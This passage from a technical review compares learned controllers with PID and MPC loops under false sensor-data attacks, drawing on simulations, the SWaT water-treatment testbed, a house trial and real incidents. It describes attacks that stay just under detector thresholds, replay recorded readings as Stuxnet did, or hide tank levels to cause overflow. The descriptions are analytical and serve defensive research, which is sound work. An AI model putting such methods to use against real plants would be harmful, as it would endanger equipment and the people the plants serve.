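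The choice of reference controllers is a bigger problem. The paper's stated comparison is with adaptive control, MPC and PID, but its results discuss only an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own parameters by a fixed rule, and a Koopman controller. A Koopman controller predicts a nonlinear plant's behavior with a linear model in transformed variables. Engineers usually fit that model to data, so the controller is arguably learned too. The discussion therefore gives no evidence that the hybrids beat an ordinary PID loop or MPC.

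It is also unclear whether the paper's scores are based on the true value or the sensor reading, because the paper uses the same symbol for the error in the control law and the error in the scores. If the scores are based on the sensor reading, a drifting reading could hide a large true error, as it does in the example tank.

The adaptive capacity score is also misleading. Under the formula used by Garcés and colleagues, the score is zero when a controller's error returns exactly to its pre-attack level and positive only when the error falls below that level. Yet they interpret a score between 0 and 1 as partial recovery, with a larger error than before the attack. A controller whose mean squared error falls from 4 before the attack to 1 afterward scores 0.75, so poor control before the attack makes a high score easier to achieve.

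The policies may also have learned when to expect the simulated sensor bias, because their inputs included the time elapsed in the run and the bias began at a set time step. This would not help them in a real plant. They could have learned the timing only if the training runs included the attacks, which the paper doesn't make clear.

None of the attacks was tailored to a particular controller, and the learned component could only adjust gains or weights within fixed bounds. The study therefore provides little evidence about a neural policy that sets the whole command, or about an attacker who exploits its gains.

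### Controllers trained on the attacks

Training under attack can improve a controller's results even if the controller can't recognise an attack. Suppose the example tank's sensor reads 10 cm low in half of the training runs and correctly in the other half. A policy without memory that minimises the average squared error would learn to hold the reported level at 0.95 m. The true level would then be 5 cm too low in normal operation and 5 cm too high under attack.

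The PI loop has no lasting error in normal operation and a 10 cm error under attack. Lowering its setpoint to 0.95 m would halve the error under attack, which is the same improvement that someone comparing the controllers only under attack would attribute to learning.

A controller can do better if other readings contradict the false one. In *DRL2FC*, Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou (2024) trained a neural policy on a simulated power grid that included attacks, and compared it with a tuned PID controller, an MPC and a linear quadratic regulator, which applies fixed optimal gains. The grid had two areas joined by a power line, and the controllers had to keep the frequency and the power exchanged between the areas at their planned values.

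The paper plots results from only one test. In it, the load in area 1 rose by 0.01 per unit (a fraction of a reference value). A false step of the same size was then added to the frequency sensor's reading in area 2. All the controllers handled the load change about equally well, but only the neural policy restored the true frequency after the false step.

The classical controllers' error is what one would expect from integral action. In the usual design, each area's controller drives β·Δf + ΔP to zero, where Δf is the reported frequency deviation, ΔP the unplanned power leaving the area and β a fixed weight. If the areas are identical and area 2's sensor reads too high by a, the grid settles where

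β·Δf + ΔP = 0 in area 1

β·(Δf + a) − ΔP = 0 in area 2

Adding the two equations gives Δf = −a/2, so the true frequency ends up too low by half the false offset.

Once such a grid has settled, however, both areas have the same frequency, so a false reading from one frequency sensor contradicts the other sensor. The neural policy appears to have received readings from both areas and could have learned to discount the false one. A classical controller could also compare the two frequencies, but the study didn't test one that did. The researchers also tested false pulses on the power-flow sensors and, separately, a growing error in a command. They say their policy outperformed the others overall, but they give no figures for the size of its advantage in any test.

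Wardell (2020), in *Deep Learning-Based, Passive Fault Tolerant Control*, also used contradictions between sensors, but kept a PID controller in the loop. His simulated plant had two pumps and four tanks, with level sensors only in the two lower tanks. Pump 1 fills lower tank 1 and an upper tank that drains into lower tank 2, so the level in lower tank 2 also gives some information about pump 1's flow.

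A recurrent neural network selects the level that the PID controller receives. This is either the reported level or one of three levels calculated from the plant's equations. The first calculation assumes that the pump is faulty, the second that the sensor is, and the third that both are. The third uses the level in tank 2 to work out the flow from pump 1, and from that flow the level in tank 1.

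Wardell tested a classical system against two learned versions. The classical system used PI control with a fault detector, and when the detector recognised a false reading, the system replaced it with an estimated level. One learned version used a single large network for each pump, and the other used a group of smaller networks.

Of the 63 main tests, one had no fault, eight had false readings from tank 1, six had faults in pump 1, and 48 had both. Another 20 tests froze the reading at its target of 10 cm while disturbing the pump. These tests imitated Stuxnet, the malware that changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. In the table, control counts as proper while the level stays within 1% of its target.

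| | PI with fault detector | Single large network | Group of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests: control never lost | 14% | 40% | 56% |
| Main tests: average steps to regain control | 117 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Frozen reading and disturbed pump: control never lost | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Frozen reading and disturbed pump: average steps to regain control | 728 | 5.0 | 24 |

No controller let a tank overflow or run dry, so the learned systems' advantage was in accuracy and speed of recovery. The PI system's average recovery times understate its delay, because runs that never recovered count as 250 steps in the main tests and 750 in the others. In half of the tests with a frozen reading and a disturbed pump, it did not recover before the run ended. The published figure of 56% for the group of networks can't be a share of 63 tests, but it matches 27 out of 48, so it may cover only the tests with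 both kinds of fault.

Wardell's networks were trained on the same types of false data used in the tests. The PI system's designers had tested it only on abrupt, proportional changes. To avoid constant false alarms, it also needed a less sensitive detector, which adds up differences over 20 steps. Its estimator used linearised equations, while the learned systems used the same nonlinear equations as the simulated plant. A PI system with the nonlinear equations and a detector tuned on the attacks might have recovered faster.

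Wardell argues that his network's training covers unforeseen attacks because every falsification reduces to a few basic effects: a value that is too high, too low, noisy, cyclical, fixed or missing. These categories are a reasonable way to organise the tests, but an attacker can choose a whole sequence of readings and adapt it to the plant's response. For example, a stealthy attack that reports the readings of a fake plant might look normal to the network. The tests also left tank 2's sensor accurate, and a false reading there would corrupt the calculation that protects tank 1.

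*Recovery of cyber manufacturing systems from false data injection attacks on sensors* (2025) covers only what happens after an attack. It compares a reinforcement-learning agent, developed to restore operation, with a PID controller in two sensor-attack scenarios. It reports significant improvements with the agent, measured by downtime, throughput and efficiency. An ordinary PID loop has no recovery procedure, so the result may mainly show that having one helps. Comparing the agent with a fixed set of restart rules would be a more demanding test.

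### Neural policies that had not trained on attacks

*Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, by Shereen, Kazari and Dán, provides the strongest evidence in favour of learned controllers. They set out to measure how vulnerable learned controllers are, and theirs is the only grid or process study that optimised attacks against each controller. Their description of the training mentions changing loads but no attacks.

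The test system was a simulated microgrid, a small power grid disconnected from the main one, with four generators. Fast PI loops held each generator's voltage near a reference, and a slower controller adjusted that reference. The attacker falsified only the readings sent to the slower controller. In the learned version, each generator had its own neural policy, which received the generator's present and previous voltage and frequency.

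Shereen and colleagues call the classical controller an MPC, but the law they give contains no prediction or optimisation. It changes each generator's voltage reference at the rate

−c·[g·(own voltage − target) + sum of differences from neighbouring generators]

where c and g are fixed gains and the differences include a correction for reactive power. This is integral control. A second version discards extreme readings from neighbours, and on this small grid it ends up using only local readings.

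The attacker was itself a reinforcement-learning agent that could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage and each frequency reading by up to 1%. The researchers trained an attack against each of the four controllers, then tried every attack on every controller. Each column below shows one controller under attack, and the figures are the largest voltage deviations as a percentage of the nominal voltage, averaged over the generators. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is another learning algorithm.

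| Attack trained against | Integral law, shared readings | Integral law, local readings | PPO policies | A2C policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral law, shared readings | 16.6 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| Integral law, local readings | 16.9 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| PPO policies | 14.3 | 10.5 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| A2C policies | 14.4 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

The neural policies kept the voltage closer to nominal under every attack. In nearly every case, falsifying the readings of two generators did almost as much harm as falsifying all four. The policies still outperformed the integral law with shared readings.

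In the table, the attack trained against the PPO policies harmed them less than any of the other three attacks did, so the training did not find the worst attack on these policies. Their worst case is at least 6.6% and could be much higher.

Shereen and colleagues suggest that random variation in the policies' outputs made it harder for the attacker to learn. But randomness can hide a weakness without removing it, because an attacker who knew the network's weights could still calculate its gains directly, as in many of the attacks on robots. The study didn't test this kind of attack.

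The neural policies may have done better largely because they lack an integral term. Under the integral law, a constant 10% bias in the readings shifts the true voltages by about 10%. A neural policy sets its reference directly, and the inner PI loops follow that reference using true readings. A policy that always chose the same reference would be immune to false readings, but it couldn't correct the voltage when the load changed. The policies may therefore have resisted the attack partly because they reacted weakly to their readings, like the proportional-only controller on the self-regulating tank.

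The same effect would help explain why even random errors did more damage to the integral law with shared readings than the trained attacks did to the neural policies. The researchers drew only positive random errors, up to the limit, so the voltage readings were 5% too high on average. An integral controller responds to such errors as it would to a constant bias.

Each run lasted only 1.2 seconds, which was long enough for the voltage to settle without an attack but too short to test slow falsifications. The researchers also tried the learning algorithms DDPG and soft actor-critic, but left them out because the results were unsatisfactory. The findings therefore apply to two algorithms that worked well on this grid. PPO was the more robust of the two, as in the study by Garcés and colleagues.

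### Random noise and false commands

*Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (2020) found reinforcement learning more robust than MPC when sensors were noisy or readings were infrequent. According to the paper, the learned policy draws on many measurements, so random errors average out, while the MPC it tested discards earlier experience at each step. This isn't evidence about falsified measurements, because an attacker can choose errors that don't average out, such as a constant bias. The result also may not apply to the many industrial MPCs that use an estimator to smooth out noise.

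Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks*, compared a learned controller with a PD controller (PID without the integral term) on a satellite and a robot arm. They report advantages for the learned controller, but their attacks altered the commands and not the measurements, so a controller could still measure the effects and correct for them.

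Comparisons for buildings and water systems are harder to find. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) focuses on protecting a learned controller, using neural networks to correct faulty temperature readings before they reach it. Ge and colleagues compared two classical controllers, PI and MPC.

### The five comparisons side by side

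The results of the four grid and process studies concern physical harm and recovery. None of the studies measured how easily an independent detector could spot the attack.

| Study | Controllers compared | Strength of the attack | Trained on attacks? | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcés and colleagues | Hybrid PID and MPC against adaptive and Koopman controllers | Drift, amplified noise or a frozen reading, not optimised | Unclear | Hybrids, on mean error and its variation |
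| Dimitropoulos and colleagues | Neural policy against PID, MPC and a linear quadratic regulator | Step of 0.01 per unit on one frequency sensor in the plotted test, not optimised | Yes | Neural policy, on restoring the frequency; about equal under load changes |
| Wardell | PID with a learned choice of level reading against PI with a fault detector | Eight types of false data on one sensor, usually with a pump fault, not optimised | Yes | Learned systems, on keeping and regaining control; no tank overflowed or ran dry under any controller |
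| *Recovery of cyber manufacturing systems from false data injection attacks on sensors* | Learned recovery agent against PID | Two sensor-attack scenarios | Designed for recovery from attacks | Recovery agent, judged by downtime, throughput and efficiency |
| Shereen and colleagues | Neural policies against integral laws labelled MPC | Up to 10% on voltage and 1% on frequency, optimised by reinforcement learning | None described | Neural policies, on largest voltage deviation |

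## What can simulations, testbeds and real attacks settle?

The four comparisons on grids and processes all used simulations, in which equations replace the plant and its sensors. Physical test plants, trials in occupied buildings and reports of real attacks can show things that a simulation can't, but so far they have shown much less about learned controllers than simulations have.

### What simulations can do and what they leave out

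In a simulation, researchers can repeat an attack thousands of times and search for the worst one without damaging any equipment. Many of the 748 Tennessee Eastman runs ended in a shutdown, and no chemical company would allow that on a real plant.

Researchers can also change only the controller. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, did this with a simulated power grid that had to stay at 60 Hz. When they falsified the commands to the actuator, a proportional-only controller left a lasting error in the frequency, and adding an integral term removed it. When they falsified the sensor, the long-term harm was the same with or without the integral term. The example tank behaves the same way under a constant bias.

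Simulations can easily leave out the limits of real equipment, as the same grid simulation shows. According to Urbina and colleagues, a sudden frequency deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can ruin generators and makes protective equipment disconnect parts of the grid. To compare detectors, they let some runs continue through much larger deviations, which they say a real system would not tolerate. If two controllers differ only in how far they let the frequency stray past that limit, the difference may never arise in practice.

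Simulations also favour any controller built on the simulator's own equations. A neural policy trained and tested in the same simulator never has to handle a sticking valve or an unmodelled delay, and neither does an MPC that uses the simulator's equations as its model. A PI loop has no model, so it benefits less. Outsiders may also struggle to simulate a particular plant accurately. Zhou and colleagues report that several state-owned operators classify their control code as confidential, and that some vendors withhold the core logic even from the operators.

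Urbina and colleagues rate three settings by how well they measure a detector's false alarms and an attack's harm:

| Setting | False alarms | Harm from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from a working plant | Well suited | Least suitable, because researchers can't attack the plant |
| Physical testbed | Partly suitable, because it is smaller than a real plant | Partly suitable, because some attacks would break equipment |
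| Simulation | Least suitable, because its false alarms are less representative | Well suited |

They count a testbed with real controllers and a simulated plant as a simulation, because equations still determine how the plant responds. None of the earlier work they surveyed had used all three settings. They used all three, with recordings from a large American water facility that has more than 100 controllers.

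### The SWaT water-treatment testbed

Their physical testbed was Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small but working purification plant in Singapore built by the research centre iTrust. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes six stages that treat about 19 litres of water per minute. They include chemical dosing, fine filtration, chlorine removal and reverse osmosis. According to *SWaT* (2016), researchers use the plant to study attacks, detectors, defences and how one failure leads to another.

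A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, runs each stage. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes how each PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, follows a fixed program and sets the valves and pumps. Some of this control is simpler than PID. For example, the program regulates acidity by starting a pump that adds hydrochloric acid when the reported pH rises above 7.05 and stopping it when the pH falls below 6.95.

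Urbina and colleagues falsified this pH reading so that it stayed high. The pump kept running and the water became dangerously acidic. Water with a pH below 5 damages membranes, pipes and even the sensors. Two detectors caught this crude attack. One checked each reading separately, and the other added up small discrepancies over time.

The researchers then considered an attacker who knows the detector and always stays just below its threshold. When the detector used a linear model of the process, the attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. With the most complex nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. A long enough attack could still cause damage with either model.

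Another SWaT experiment used a tank much like the example tank. The PLC shuts the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attacks began when the level was 0.5 m and made the reported level rise more slowly than the true one. If the reported level rises half as fast as the true level, the water reaches the rim just as the PLC shuts the inlet.

The detector that checked each reading separately could prevent a spill only at settings that also produced many false alarms. The detector that added up discrepancies prevented a spill with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is a rough estimate, because the run without attacks lasted eight hours and produced only about three false alarms at this setting.

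For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran SWaT continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensor readings and actuator states every second. The first seven days had no attacks, and the researchers launched 36 over the last four. In one, they switched off a tank's outlet pump and held the tank's level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes to try to make the tank overflow. The plant took nearly two hours to settle again. In another, they raised a different tank's reading to 1,100 mm for seven minutes, and the PLC kept pumping water out while the true level fell below the tank's low mark. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a similar attack, in which a constant reading hides a falling level and the pump may overheat.

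Zhou and colleagues tested their recovered control formulas on the recordings made by Goh and colleagues. These recordings are suitable for testing detectors, but they can't show how another controller would have performed. A neural policy would have moved the valves differently, which would have changed every later reading. Feeding it the recorded readings would show which commands it gives, but not how the water would respond.

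None of these SWaT experiments used a learned controller, so they are evidence about programmed control and about detection. The safety of programmed control also depends on how the program is written. Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues modelled three of SWaT's stages in *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems* and showed that an attacker who controls a single actuator could make the original design unsafe. They then changed the control logic and some physical parameters, and proved that the revised plant stays safe whatever one actuator does. If the attacker controls two or more, no control program can guarantee safety. These attacks used false commands rather than false readings, but a learned controller would still have to meet a much higher standard to match the revised design than to match the original.

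Researchers could test a learned controller on SWaT, because iTrust lets them load their own code into the PLCs. But the tank's valve and pump are either on or off, so the test would compare the learned controller with simple switching rules. A comparison with PI control would need actuators that can take intermediate positions.

### A month of each controller in one house

The wheeled robot that left its track was a physical machine running a learned controller under attack, but the attack changed numbers inside the robot's software. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller and an MPC for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana, with no attacker.

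The learned controller was a hybrid in which reinforcement learning adjusted an MPC's thermal model and cost weights every day. The ordinary MPC used the same type of model with fixed parameters. Both set the heat pump's thermostat once an hour.

| | Ordinary MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, corrected for outdoor temperature | 18% | 21% |
| Energy saved, also corrected for indoor temperature | 11% | 8% |
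| Average indoor temperature (occupants' average preference: 19.5 °C) | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |

Neither difference in savings was statistically significant. The learned controller's apparent lead came partly from keeping the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The two trials took place two winters apart, so the researchers had to correct for the weather.

Much of the trouble came from things that simulations usually leave out. Communication and measurement failures interrupted the learned controller five times, with about seven days lost. Both controllers read the air temperature in a duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere, so the heating often stopped earlier than planned. These mismatches produced misleading training data, which may help explain why, by the end of the month, the learned model implied that sunshine cooled the house.

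Mulayim and colleagues point out that a command lost on its way to the thermostat affects a fixed MPC only briefly, but a controller that is still learning may record the command as carried out and adjust its model to fit the result. They recommend confirming that the thermostat accepted each command before the controller learns from the result. That check would not catch a false reading, because the command would still have been carried out.

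On the example tank, learning from false readings could cause harm that outlasts the attack. Suppose the MPC that assumes a constant outflow also uses the last few minutes of readings to learn how much water its valve delivers. With the reading stuck at 0.9 m, the valve passes 0.012 cubic metres per second but the reported level doesn't rise, so the learning program estimates the inflow at only 0.010. If true readings return before the tank overflows, the controller now lets in 20% more water than it calculates. The level settles about 8 cm too high and stays there until the program has learned from true readings. The same MPC without learning would bring the level back to 1.0 m, and a neural policy with fixed weights can't be damaged this way either.

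The house also had protection that didn't depend on the choice of controller. A fixed rule prohibited setpoints below 17 °C. Because the thermostat had its own sensor, the rule would still have kept the house from getting too cold if someone had falsified the duct reading. However, the separate sensor caused problems for both controllers.

Trials like this are rare. Mulayim and colleagues counted only 43 days of earlier published tests of reinforcement learning in homes. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports only simulated experiments because deployment on site was too difficult.

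### Attacks on working plants

Reports of real attacks show what intruders do, but they contain no comparison, because nobody repeats the attack on the same plant with a different controller. Castellanos and colleagues list seven confirmed cases:

- a sewage system in Australia
- a nuclear enrichment facility in Iran
- the Ukrainian power grid
- a German steel mill
- a paper mill in Louisiana
- oil systems in the Middle East
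- a water utility in Florida

They write that in every case the attacker sent malicious commands to the physical process. Such commands bypass the control law, so these incidents provide little evidence about how different control laws respond to false readings.

The control-security analyst Ralph Langner described in 2013 how one version of the Stuxnet malware used false readings in Iran. It recorded normal sensor values and replayed them to the program that protected the centrifuges, while operating the valves itself. The protection program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves. It was an ordinary industrial control program, and a neural policy in its place would have been just as powerless.

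In January 2024, an attack with malware called FrostyGoop left more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, without heating for almost two days. The security company Dragos reported that the attackers sent commands to the heating controllers, which caused inaccurate measurements and malfunctions. That description doesn't separate the effect of the inaccurate measurements from the effect of the commands.

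Neither account mentions a learned controller. This is only weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because few plants use them and attackers would rarely encounter one. Owners may also keep attacks secret.

### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test would compare a PI loop, an MPC and a neural policy that control the same plant about equally well when the readings are true. Otherwise the test may favor slow controllers. If the high-gain controller on the tank with the delayed valve had been a neural network, the tank's faster overflow would have looked like a weakness of learned control.

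All three controllers should also receive the same sensor readings, so that nobody mistakes the benefit of an extra sensor for a benefit of learning. The neural policy that restored the frequency of a two-area grid, for instance, appears to have received readings from both areas. If a policy trains on false readings, the engineers who tune the PI loop and its detector should have those readings too.

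Each controller should face an attack designed to harm it. An attack calculated from a network's gradients might hardly affect a PI loop, which would then look safer than it is. The attackers should also have access to the same sensors, the same limits on the size and duration of the falsification, equivalent knowledge of the controller, and the same number of trial runs. Even then, the search for attacks may miss the worst one, as it did in the microgrid study by Shereen and colleagues. Researchers should therefore try every attack on every controller and use the worst result for each controller.

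Detectors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises more alarms usually catches more attacks. Urbina and colleagues propose measuring how much harm an undetected attacker can do per unit of time, at a given average interval between false alarms. They prefer an interval to a percentage because a percentage that sounds low can still mean frequent alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that checks once a second would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

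Researchers also have to set the detector's threshold separately for each controller. If one controller moves the valve abruptly and the detector's model predicts the response poorly, discrepancies will be larger even without an attack. The threshold then has to be higher, which lets an attacker falsify measurements by more without being detected. A shared threshold would hide this disadvantage, because it would appear only as extra false alarms.

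Tests should run with interlocks switched on, so that they don't count harm that the real plant would prevent. With a float switch at 1.8 m, the example tank never overflows under any controller. The test should also record how often and how soon the interlock trips, and how much production is lost. With the reading stuck at 0.9 m, the water reaches the switch after about 250 seconds under the PI loop and 400 seconds under proportional-only control.

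Researchers need to measure harm by the true state of the plant, using an instrument the attacker can't reach. If they used the reported level instead, a flood caused by slow drift would count as good control. They should also choose which type of harm to measure before the test. In the five-room building, MPC did better than PI on comfort but worse on energy use, so researchers who chose the measure afterwards could pick the winner.

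Finally, the test needs many PI and MPC tunings and many training runs. With only one of each, an unusually good or bad example could decide the result. The two classical Tennessee Eastman designs differed widely on individual sensors, and training results vary too. If one training run in ten produced a fragile policy, a test with five runs would miss it 59% of the time. The test would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one fragile policy.

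Most of this work would have to be done in simulation, because it would take many runs and could damage equipment. Even on the SWaT testbed, Urbina and colleagues could not test attacks that switch pumps on and off rapidly, because the pumps would have broken. Researchers could then use a testbed to repeat the most harmful simulated attacks that its equipment can withstand, and check whether the controllers still rank in the same order. Some industrial operators may already have suitable facilities. According to Zhou and colleagues, operators usually give their security contractors access to realistic in-house test systems that run the same control logic as the plant.
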